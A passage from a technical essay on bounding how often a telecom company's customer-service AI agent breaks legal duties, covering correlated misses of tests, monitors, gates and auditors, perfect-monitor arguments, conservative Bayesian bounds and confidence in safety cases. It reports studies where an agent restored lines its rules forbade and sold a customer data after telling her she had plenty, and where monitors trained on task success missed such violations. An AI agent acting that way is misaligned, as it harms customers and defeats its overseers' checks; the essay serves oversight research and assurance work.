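The faults have to come from outside the company's reading of the law, or the study will miss the most important blind spot. Outside lawyers could take them from court rulings, regulators' decisions and complaints against other telecom companies. They should keep the conversations whose lawfulness they disagree about and report the results under each interpretation. One of Yang's collections excludes 31 of 224 cases because a human reviewer disagreed with the original label. Excluding disputed cases about legal duties would remove many of those on which checks seem most likely to fail together.

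A moderately sized study could reveal a strong overlap. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of 100 unrelated violations of one duty. If they fail independently, there is about a 2% chance that both checks miss four or more of the same violations. If they overlap as much as the two judges in Yang's first comparison, the chance is about three-quarters. Ruling out a mild overlap takes far more data. To show that the joint miss rate is below 2%, the company would need about 525 unrelated violations with no more than five joint misses. It would need that many for each duty, so a regulator or an industry body may be better placed to pay for the study.

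The researchers should also repeat the trial, changing one feature of a check at a time. They could first replace the judge's model and keep its instructions, then return to the original model and replace the company's legal reading with an outside lawyer's. If the second change reduces joint misses much more than the first, the company should pay for another legal opinion before another model.

A further comparison would show whether the judge tends to overlook the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing a check's miss rate on flaws the builder produced by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If the judge misses 24% of the misleading statements that the agent writes unprompted, but only 8% of those that people wrote for the trial, the ratio is 3. A trial that used only the human-written statements would then understate the judge's miss rate on the agent's own statements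 by a factor of three.

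## Bounds that hold without independence

The telecom company doesn't know how much the misses of its three layers overlap, and it can't learn this from any published study. It can still calculate upper bounds that hold regardless of the overlap. These bounds are higher than the multiplicative estimate, and each depends on its own conditions.

### What separate miss rates allow

A violation escapes every layer only if it escapes each one, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest separate miss rate. For two checks there is also a lower limit:

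```
max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p1, p2)
```

In the staged trial from the first section, the monitor missed 10% of violations and the auditors missed 20%. From these two rates alone, the joint miss rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. It was 6%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, which is also in this range, but the rates alone are no reason to prefer that estimate to any other value in the range.

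The upper limit is more useful in the example with two kinds of violation, where the tests and the monitor each missed 14.5% of 10,000 violations, so at most 1,450 could take effect. The true number was about 1,020, but multiplying the miss rates gave only 210.

The limit holds only if the company measured the miss rates on the right violations. If its engineers planted only violations that the company's lawyers recognise, they would measure a miss rate of 5% for each layer and conclude that at most 500 violations take effect, half the true number.

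Suppose the company has calculated, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the miss rate of each of three layers, and it reports the lowest bound. There is up to a 15% chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong, so the company can claim only 85% confidence. If it chooses which layer's bound to report before running the trials, it can claim 95%.

By this reasoning, a second layer improves the bound only if it misses fewer violations than the first. To get credit for a weaker layer that catches different violations, the company needs another kind of measurement.

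### Measuring each layer on what got past the last

The chain rule of probability gives the joint miss rate exactly, whatever the overlap. The vertical bar means "given that":

```
joint miss rate = P(tests miss)
                × P(monitor misses | tests missed)
                × P(auditors miss | tests and monitor missed)
```

In the example with two kinds of violation, the tests miss 14.5% of violations. The monitor misses 70.5% of the violations that the tests missed, and the auditors miss 98% of what remains. Multiplying these rates gives 10%, which is the correct share of violations that all three miss. The monitor's overall miss rate of 14.5% is also correct, but it covers all violations, most of which the tests catch.

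To apply the rule, the company can reuse its monitor trial, in which the monitor missed 20 of 200 planted violations. It mixes those 20 runs with lawful ones and gives the mixed set to the auditors. Suppose the auditors miss 12 of the 20 violations, or 60%. The joint miss rate is then 10% × 60%, or 6%.

Because the monitor missed only 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on the auditors' miss rate for those runs is about 78%. Multiplying it by the monitor's upper bound of 14% gives an upper bound of 11% on the rate at which both miss. The confidence is only 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The company gets a tighter bound by counting the joint misses directly. There were 12 in 200 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 9.5% with 95% confidence.

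Direct counting requires a trial in which every layer examines the same violations. The chain rule also works when the evidence comes from separate trials. For example, tests can measure how often the agent attempts a violation, and planted violations can be used to measure how often the monitor misses one.

### Keeping different kinds of evidence apart

A company that runs several checks has figures that describe different things. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool proposes a way of sorting them in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (October 2026), in which each piece of evidence supports one type of claim.

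| Type of claim | What it states | Example from the telecom company |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A rule holds in every run of a stated system, under stated assumptions. | The gate refuses every contract change without a consent entry. |
| Suite | A rule applied in a named set of runs, and no run broke it. | No test scenario led to marketing after an objection. |
| Risk bound | The probability of a violation is below a figure, at a stated confidence, for a stated population of runs. | At most 0.19% of unflagged runs contain a violation. |
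| Descriptive | A figure that establishes none of these | The number of runs the monitor flagged last year |

Huang enters these claims in a ledger that lists each obligation, the system it applies to and the type of claim it requires. An obligation is established if the evidence meets the requirement. It is addressed but not established if the company has a suitable method whose results fall short, and unaddressed if none of its methods could supply the evidence. For the telecom company, the duty to pass on deletion requests is unaddressed while its only check is a gate. The duty becomes addressed once auditors check the files after the one-month deadline, and established once they have read enough runs to support the tolerated rate.

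The company can combine the claims in its ledger only in certain ways. It can add the risk bounds for its five duties if it also adds the chances that each bound is wrong, as it did when it divided up its lawfulness claim. An exact claim adds zero to the sum, but a clean test suite can't be counted as zero because it covers only the runs in the suite. The company also can't use the gate's exact claim for a version of the agent that runs without the gate. Two checks trained on the same labels count as one piece of evidence.

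### Why a low failure rate does not show compliance

Companies often measure how often an agent completes its task, and a bound on failed tasks can look like evidence of lawful conduct. Huang proves that it implies nothing about violations unless the company also bounds the violations in successful runs:

```
P(violation) ≤ P(task fails) + P(task succeeds, with a violation)
```

Suppose the telecom company is 95% confident that its agent fails at most 3% of tasks, and 95% confident that at most 0.2% of runs succeed but contain a violation. It can then claim with 90% confidence that at most 3.2% of runs contain a violation. Without the second figure, every successful run could contain one, because selling a tariff counts as a completed task even if the customer has objected to marketing.

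Huang tested the ledger on 456 published runs of a simulated telecom agent, which attempted each of 114 tasks four times. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Huang added checks one at a time and counted how many different runs they had flagged together.

| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged in total |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 rules from the company's policy | 391 |
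| Support check | An action or claim that the agent's own findings don't support | 401 |
| Trained monitor | Early signs that the task will fail | 407 |

One of the 19 rules forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after reading that the line's contract has ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome.

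The support check found a different kind of fault. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of her 15 GB, told her she had plenty left, and then sold her another gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no rules, because it had checked her usage and the price and stayed below the top-up limit.

The trained monitor had learned from the benchmark's scores. It detected 161 of the 231 failed tasks but none of the 30 restored lines. When Huang trained it on breaches of that rule instead, it detected 22 of the 30, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false. A second set of runs, with a different model, gave a similar result. The original monitor's agreement with the benchmark could also mislead an assessor. Both flagged 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance, but this agreement came from the monitor's training.

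None of the checks flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang says this doesn't show that those runs were compliant. Each check tests for one kind of failure, so a run that failed in some other way would pass them all.

Even when an agent never breaks a rule, the tests support only a modest claim about its violation rate. In 456 runs, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. These runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task resemble each other, much like variants of one test template. The upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66% if all the runs were independent, but it rises to 2.6% if only the tasks are counted as independent.

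Huang also replayed the 30 restorations through a gate, which refused every one. This supports an exact claim about a system with the gate, as long as every restoration passes through the gate and the gate keeps the record of the ended contract. Nobody continued the runs to see what the agent would do after a refusal.

The flag counts don't measure unlawful conduct, since the rules are company policy and some of them concern the order of technical checks. Huang also used simplified versions of the published methods, because the aim was to test the accounting. The study's most useful result for a lawfulness claim is that a check trained on success can fail to detect violations that accompany success.

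### Combining the telecom company's evidence

The telecom company now has several ways to bound the number of violations that take effect in a year of 1,000,000 runs. The figures come from the earlier sections and are illustrative.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a year | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tests alone, counted as 300 independent templates | 1% | 10,000 | 95% |
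| Clean tests and monitor trial | 1% × 14% | 1,400 | 90% |
| Clean audit, taking the auditors' sensitivity as 80% | 0.19% | 1,900 | 95% |
| Clean audit, with a bound on the sensitivity | 0.22% | 2,200 | 90% |

The figure of 1,400 relies on the chain rule, so the 14% must be the monitor's miss rate on the agent's real attempts. The figure is valid only if the planted violations resemble those attempts and the test scenarios resemble live use. The miss rate must also apply to whole runs rather than single actions. The audit figures do not require these conditions, but they depend on how well the auditors recognise violations.

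The rows aren't directly comparable, because their confidence levels differ. To reach 95% confidence for the tests and the monitor together, the company needs 97.5% for each. The bounds then rise to about 1.2% and 15%, and their product to 0.18%, or 1,800 violations. The same adjustment raises the audit figure with measured sensitivity to about 2,800. Before it sees the results, the company should decide which figure to report. If it picks the lowest figure afterward, it has to add up the chances of error for all of them.

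None of these figures meets the company's limit of 1,000. But if the monitor had missed 8 of the 200 planted violations instead of 20, the bound from tests and monitor would be about 950 at 95% confidence.

The audit can also show that the other calculation is wrong. If 1,400 of the year's runs contained a violation, auditors with a sensitivity of 80% would find about two in their sample of 2,000, and the chance of their finding seven or more would be below 1%. If they found that many, the company should conclude that its scenarios or its planted violations were unrepresentative, and stop using the figure of 1,400.

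A clean audit gives no such warning about violations that no layer recognises, such as the 1,000 offers to departing customers that the company's lawyers wrongly consider lawful. All the bounds in the table exclude these violations, and adding runs or planted violations wouldn't change that.

Outside lawyers could bound the violations that the company recognises and those it doesn't together. In the earlier example they caught 70% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so they catch at least half of either kind. If they read 2,000 random unflagged runs and find no violations, the upper bound is 0.15% divided by 0.5, which is 0.3%, or 3,000 violations a year at 95% confidence, treating the 50% catch rate as known. This is the highest of the audit figures, but it is the only one that covers violations outside the company's reading of the law.

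### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have a simple model for equipment that shares causes of failure, such as two identical pumps that a single flood could disable. They assume that a fixed share of each pump's failures, called the beta factor (β), comes from causes that disable both. The rest of the failures are independent. Applied to two checks with the same miss rate p, the model gives:

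```
joint miss rate ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²
```

If β is 0, this is the multiplicative estimate. If β is 1, it is the miss rate of a single check.

In the example with two kinds of violation, the tests and the monitor each miss 1,450 violations, 1,000 of them because of the shared legal reading. β is therefore about 0.69, and the formula gives a joint miss rate of 10.2%, which matches the true figure. Yang compared two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, so β is a little under half.

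The model separates shared causes of failure from the rest, so the company can see where to spend money. However, the company can get a value for β only by measuring joint failures or asking experts to guess. A measured value also goes out of date, because β rises as the layers improve. Once the tests and the monitor catch every violation under the company's own reading of the law, a β of 0.69 would predict a joint miss rate of about 7%, but the actual rate would be 10%.

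Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, write that they know of no rigorous way to justify informal claims about degrees of dependence. They prefer an approach that does not need a figure for the degree of dependence, though it works only for certain designs.

### A simple gate that may be perfect

The approach grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proposed asking how likely such a simple system is to contain any design fault at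 all.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. The argument has two steps:

```
P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
             = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

The first step holds because a perfect B never fails. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does, though it might sometimes work. The second step can multiply the two probabilities because B is either perfect or imperfect, and this doesn't change from one occasion to the next. If A fails, the occasion was probably difficult, which would make an ordinary fallible system more likely to fail too, but A's failure is not evidence about whether B contains a fault.

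This reasoning treats the two probabilities as known. In practice assessors estimate them, and one doubt can affect both estimates. An assessor who sees A fail in testing might wonder whether anyone understood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C:

```
P(both fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failures and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection. The total is then 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than 1 in 100,000 for common causes. Under that limit, improving A and B can at best halve the total.

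Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a simple monitor that watches a complex system, as the gate watches the telecom company's agent. The marketing gate doesn't qualify, because it depends on a classifier whose accuracy varies from message to message, so it has a miss rate and can't be perfect. The gate for contract changes only checks whether the customer's file contains a consent entry. Engineers could plausibly verify that it does this every time, that the agent can't change a contract without going through the gate, and that the agent can't create the entry itself.

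However, a perfect monitor also needs a correct specification. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. As Littlewood and Rushby explain, the monitor worked as designed, but its designers had given it the wrong condition to check.

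A misread law also makes the gate imperfect. Suppose the company's lawyers decide that consent for one phone line covers every line on the account, and a court later disagrees. A gate that applies their decision without error still lets unlawful changes through.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the agent changes a contract in 50,000 runs a year and attempts a change without consent in 1,000 of them. The company thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault in the gate or a way around it, and a 2% chance that the lawyers have misread the law. The misreading belongs in C, because the tests that counted the agent's attempts used the same reading. Littlewood and Rushby would assume that the system then fails every time. For the telecom company, the worst case is that all 50,000 contract changes are unlawful:

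```
expected violations a year ≤ 2% × 50,000 + 1% × 1,000
                           = 1,000 + 10
```

The company tolerates 20 violations of this duty. Further work on the code could remove at most 10 expected violations, while doubt about the law accounts for 1,000. The company would do better to make the gate stricter than any plausible reading of the law requires, for instance by requiring a separate consent entry for each line. The gate would then refuse some valid changes, which customers would have to confirm again.

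The total of 1,010 is an average over very different outcomes. There is at least a 97% chance that no violation occurs, and a small chance that thousands do. The company's lawfulness claim requires 99% confidence for each duty, so the gate doesn't yet support it. If even one unlawful change got past the gate, the company could no longer claim the gate is perfect and would have to go back to estimating a miss rate.

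If the company is unsure of the probabilities themselves, it can multiply its two figures and add its doubts about them, as Littlewood and Povyakalo show. For example, if it is 95% confident in its figure for the agent's attempts and 95% confident in its figure for the gate's imperfection, it can be at least 90% confident in the product. They stress that none of their results apply when both systems are certain to fail sometimes. The earlier product of 1% and 14% is legitimate for a different reason: the 14% is meant to be the miss rate on the attempts themselves.

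### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who is 90% confident that at most 0.14% of runs contain a violation leaves a 10% chance that the rate is higher, without saying how much higher it could be. In principle, the assessor can address this with Bayesian statistics. This requires a prior, which states how likely each possible violation rate is and is updated as evidence arrives, but few people can defend a complete prior.

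Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the result for the worst prior that is consistent with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work this out for someone who has a doubt of x that the failure rate is below y. Before any further evidence, the worst-case probability of failure is:

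```
x + y − x·y
```

Suppose the telecom company treats its 90% confidence in the 0.14% bound as a 90% degree of belief, which is itself a judgement. The formula then gives 10.1%, or about 101,000 expected violations a year. Most of that figure comes from the 10% doubt, because the system might always fail if the bound is wrong.

If auditors who catch 80% of violations read 2,000 random runs and find none, the audit is equivalent to about 1,600 perfectly judged runs. They would almost certainly have found a violation if the rate were 1% or more. With these figures, the method of Bishop and colleagues reduces the worst case to about 1,425 expected violations a year. The clean audit therefore rules out nearly all the harm that the 10% doubt could conceal, without assuming that the layers fail independently.

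More clean runs would hardly help, because the result can't fall below 1,400. The company has said only that the rate is probably below 0.14%, so the worst prior puts all of that belief at exactly 0.14%. To get a lower result, the company has to defend a second belief, which for a simple gate could be that it has some chance of being perfect. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert starts out 50% sure that a system is free of faults and 99% sure that it fails on less than 0.05% of demands. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the expert can be at least 62% sure that it is free of faults, and the worst-case probability of failure is about 0.02%. Nobody could reasonably be that confident that an agent that discusses tariffs with customers is free of faults.

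This caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the cautious approach with a common prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. An assessor with that prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor who assumes only three facts about the same prior needs about ten times as many, 46,861 in one example.

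If the software fails once during the test, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. These figures assume that repairing the fault changed nothing, which is more cautious than restarting the count. If the assessor's stated beliefs are too limited, a single failure can make it impossible to support any claim, however many successes follow.

The worst-case prior also depends on the question. A company that has calculated the worst-case prior for next month's runs can't reuse it to bound the violation rate. Salako and Muhammad add that even slight correlation between test runs can significantly affect the results, though their own calculation assumes independent runs.

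*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines assessors who doubt that test runs are independent. For a system that nobody believes could be perfect, a growing series of clean runs can eventually reduce confidence in the bound. A very long clean series could also mean that the runs are near copies of each other, in which case the later ones add almost no information. An assessor has good reason to suspect this of the telecom company's 3,000 variants of 300 templates, but much less reason to suspect it of the company's random audit sample.

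## How much confidence the whole argument earns

The telecom company claims that at most 0.1% of its agent's runs breach a listed duty. That figure is a limit on how often violations occur, not the probability that the argument behind it is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts are right 95% of the time. The 95% is a measure of how far to trust the forecaster, separate from the prediction itself.

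Confidence in this sense is a degree of belief, which can differ from the 95% attached to a statistical bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how to combine it with the risk. Suppose the company is 95% confident that its argument is sound, and expects 10,000 violations a year if it isn't:

```
expected violations = 95% × 1,000 + 5% × 10,000
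                    = 950 + 500
                    = 1,450
```

Raising the confidence to 99% would reduce the total to 1,090, even though the claimed rate stays the same. The 10,000 figure is the hardest to defend, because if the company's reasoning about its agent is wrong, it has little idea how the agent behaves.

### One misreading and six sub-claims

Suppose the company's lawyers decide that only the account holder can object to marketing or restrict who sees call records. A father holds the account for his daughter's phone, and she has objected to marketing. Under the lawyers' reading, the agent may still send her offers and show her father a list of her calls. A court later holds that the law protects her too.

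This mistake undermines the company's claims about two duties, marketing and disclosure. Each claim depends on three sub-claims, about the agent's attempts, the gate's misses and how closely the tests resemble live use. All six lose their support because the testers, engineers and auditors worked from the same mistaken reading. The company can no longer support its total rate or its main claim that the agent is acceptably lawful.

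The evidence for the other three duties may still be good, but lawyers who misread two duties may have misread a third. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) argue in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that discovering one false assumption can be a sign that people don't understand the system well in general.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

If a claim holds only when all its sub-claims hold, there are two simple ways to calculate confidence in it. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each sub-claim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where a doubt is one minus the confidence:

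```
product:        confidence = c1 × c2 × ... × cn
sum of doubts:  confidence ≥ 1 − (d1 + d2 + ... + dn)
```

The product rule is exact if the sub-claims are independent. Otherwise, each factor has to be the confidence in a sub-claim given that the earlier ones are true. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one sub-claim is false cannot exceed the sum of each one's chance of being false. Bloomfield and Rushby correctly describe it as a bound that also holds for correlated claims, though Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independence.

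For example, suppose the company is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims, and all its doubt concerns the lawyers' reading. Then the six are either all true or all false, so the chance that they are all true is 95%. The product rule wrongly gives 74%. Adding up the doubts gives "at least 70%", which is true but not very informative.

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. In this part, the developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The argument consists of three claims based on evidence and four side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step in the reasoning is valid. With illustrative probabilities for these seven components, the product rule gave about 20% confidence and the sum of doubts gave zero.

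Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, for overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%, whichever rule they used. The two rules agree closely here because the doubts are so small that their overlap hardly matters. They think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of these components, and a complete safety case has many more components.

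The telecom company's tree would have at least 20 components: three sub-claims for each of five duties, the completeness of the list of duties, the tolerated rates, the legal reading, and two assumptions about the log and the tools. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each component would need 99.75% confidence, and few lawyers would be that confident in their reading of "misleading".

Under these rules, leaving one claim without evidence limits confidence in the whole argument. Before the first annual audit, the company has only its engineers' judgement that the tests resemble live use. If they are 80% sure, and the company is 99.5% confident in each of the other two sub-claims about marketing, adding the doubts together leaves 79% confidence for that duty. More tests of the same kind could not raise this above 80%, and confidence in the main claim can't exceed 80% either.

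Barrett and colleagues suggest getting these probabilities from a panel of language models acting as experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But the models may agree only because they make the same errors.

### Several lines of evidence for one claim

Under both rules, adding a component lowers confidence or at best leaves it unchanged, because every component has to hold. In a multi-legged argument, each leg is a line of evidence for the same claim, so adding a leg can raise confidence. Assessors used a two-legged argument for the software in Sizewell B's primary protection system. A British defence standard suggested pairing a logical proof with statistical tests.

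Bloomfield and Littlewood separate two reasons to doubt a leg of an argument. Its evidence may be misleading by chance, or one of its assumptions may be false. Suppose each doubt is 10%, and assume pessimistically that the claim is false whenever one of the leg's assumptions is. With one leg, the total doubt is then 10% × 90% + 10%, or 19%, so confidence in the claim is 81%.

For two such legs, let r be the chance that the assumptions of both are false. If the company gives itself no extra credit when both legs are sound, the remaining doubt is:

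```
doubt = 10% × (1 − r) + r
```

| Chance that both legs rest on false assumptions | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1%, as if the assumptions were independent | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, so that they are always false together | 81% |

In the last row, the added leg adds no confidence, because anything that undermines one leg also undermines the other. The telecom company's audit is close to this case if its auditors interpret the law the same way as its testers, and most of the doubt about assumptions concerns that interpretation.

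Combining legs of different kinds can give much more confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider a proof that would make the claim certain if its assumptions held. The proof alone gives 90% confidence, testing alone gives 81%, and together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. But they think it is unreasonable to simply claim that independence, for much the same reason that engineers can't assume separately written programs fail independently.

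### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study testing and proof as evidence for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities it influences, with a table of probabilities for each.

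The proof shows that the system meets its specification, so it depends on the specification being correct. The tests depend on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right. Engineers derive the oracle from the specification, so an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. For the telecom company, the lawyers' reading corresponds to the specification and the reviewers' verdicts to the oracle.

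Under one plausible set of beliefs, either leg of the argument alone left 12% doubt, and both together left 4.5%. How much the second leg helps depends heavily on the connection between the specification and the test oracle. In another example, the assessor started with 20% doubt about the specification, then saw a successful proof and 4,602 clean tests. The remaining doubt about the claim was 0.02% if the oracle would still be correct whenever the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle would be wrong too.

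Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful result lowered confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Either result alone raises the assessor's confidence, but adding the successful proof to the clean tests lowers it. In this example, the assessor thinks that fewer than 1% of systems are free of faults, so very few would pass a proof against a correct specification. The model assumes that every system would pass a proof against an incorrect one. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, and the clean tests then provide no evidence about the system.

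Even a single leg can have this effect. In another example, 17,921 tests with no detected failures reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the assessor began to suspect that the oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts assess real systems, and they concede that some of the beliefs in their examples look unrealistic. Their pessimistic assumptions about incorrect specifications probably exaggerate the effect. But their reasoning applies to an audit with surprisingly good results. Suppose the telecom company has good reason to expect violations in 0.15% of unflagged runs, and thinks there is a 5% chance that its auditors can't recognise them. Competent auditors, who catch 80% of violations, would have only a 9% chance of finding none in 2,000 runs. If the audit is clean and the company still expects violations in 0.15%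 of runs, it should raise its estimate of the chance that the auditors can't recognise them from 5% to about 37%. It could investigate by planting violations that fall outside its own reading of the law in the next sample.

### Choosing the rule that fits the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby used the product and sum-of-doubts rules throughout their earlier work on Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases. In December 2025 they stopped recommending these rules for general use, because the rules give very low confidence in any large argument and largely ignore its structure. Their new method depends on how the sub-claims divide up the reasons for doubting the claim above them. The table applies their rules to three sub-claims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

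| Relation between the sub-claims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they remove doubts about the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Contained: one removes every doubt that the others remove | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by share of the risk | 86.5% |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, each given that the earlier sub-claims hold | 76.1% |

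The partitioned result uses weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The cumulative result uses 89% and 95% for the later sub-claims, because confidence in them is higher once the earlier ones hold. For the same three sub-claims, the old product rule gives 61.2% and the sum of doubts gives 55%. An author could therefore make an argument look much stronger just by calling its sub-claims diverse.

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence by the assessor's confidence that the chosen relation between the legs of the argument is correct. Two diverse legs with 95% and 90% confidence give 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the legs are diverse and independent, the figure falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the better leg alone. An unsure assessor can instead use the contained rule, which is safe however much the legs overlap.

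The telecom company's tests and monitor are cumulative, because the limit of 1,400 violations a year holds only if the estimates of the attempt rate and the monitor's miss rate are both correct. The company has 90% confidence in that limit.

The audit supports a limit on violations without using either of those figures, so it is a separate leg. It gives 90% confidence in a limit of 2,200. The larger of the two limits is wrong only if both are wrong, so if chance errors are the only concern, the diverse rule applies:

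```
doubt about 2,200 = 10% × 10% = 1%
```

Both legs also rely on the lawyers' reading. If the company is 95% confident in that reading, its confidence that at most 2,200 runs a year break the law is 95% × 99%, or about 94%. One leg alone gives 85.5%. Further legs that use the same reading couldn't raise the total above 95%. The company claims there are at most 1,000 violations, and 94% confidence in a limit of 2,200 wouldn't support that.

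The sum of doubts remains the right rule for the five duties, even though they look partitioned, because the company claims that its agent stays within all five allowances. If the company is 99% confident about each of four duties and 50% confident about the fifth, an equally weighted average gives 89%, but the chance that all five claims are true can't exceed 50%. A weighted average would suit a claim about the next run, which might be a renewal, a tariff change or a question about a bill.

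### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability can't distinguish a duty that nobody has tested from one with equally strong evidence for and against it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, address this with subjective logic. They divide the assessment of each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. An untested claim is 100% uncertain. With r results in favour and s against, the usual formulas are:

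```
belief      = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief   = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
```

If a reviewer checks the marketing classifier's labels on 98 messages and finds them all correct, belief that the classifier works is 98% and uncertainty is 2%. Suppose a colleague also checks 98 messages and finds every label correct. If the two checked different messages, their evidence is independent and the company can use cumulative fusion, which adds the results. Belief rises to 99% and uncertainty halves. If they checked the same messages, the company should use averaging fusion, which leaves both figures unchanged.

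This treats repeated evidence more clearly than the product rule does, but the company still has to decide which operation applies. The auditors and testers may read different conversations but use the same interpretation of the law, so their evidence is partly shared. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that independence often fails in practice, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model, but leave a systematic treatment of such overlaps to future work.

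Each step of the reasoning also has an opinion attached to it, which in the example is 95% belief and 5% uncertainty. Even with perfect evidence at the bottom of the argument, belief in the top claim is only 86%. With more realistic evidence, the result is 74% belief, 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty. The telecom company could use this split to decide what to do next, making repairs to address disbelief and gathering more evidence to address uncertainty.

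Bloomfield and Rushby consider earlier methods of this type a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because those methods are meant to assess the logic, the counter-arguments and the strength of the evidence in one calculation. They prefer to settle the logic and the counter-arguments before assigning any numbers.

### NASA's objections to the numbers

In 2016 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a study of twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They altered the published examples and found that every method could give implausible results, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount.

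In one example, an argument has about 20 sub-claims, 19 of them well supported and one very weak. Many methods of calculating confidence still score the overall claim highly, because the strong sub-claims outweigh the weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their reviewers would reject the weak sub-claim before calculating anything, leaving the claim above it unsupported. That works for an obvious weakness, but if every reviewer shares the misreading that makes a sub-claim false, they will all judge the argument sound.

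In another example, two sub-claims have 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their formula already allows a better answer, which is to give the ten parts together the weight of the original sub-claim, so that the result stays at 72.5%.

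In the published example most relevant to a lawfulness claim, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but the method used lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A company using that method could have almost no confidence that it had listed all the laws that apply to its agent and still report high confidence that the agent acts lawfully. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in completeness, so 85% gives 76.5% overall. They would reject outright an argument with only 0.01% confidence in completeness.

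Critics also worry that numbers suggest more precision than anybody has. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this can be dangerous and cite the Challenger disaster, in which engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

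For the telecom company, the numbers are more useful for comparing options than for reaching a verdict. The 95% confidence in the legal reading is a guess, but under any similar guess, a second legal opinion would add more confidence than another 2,000 test runs.

### Three defeaters and the claims they reopen

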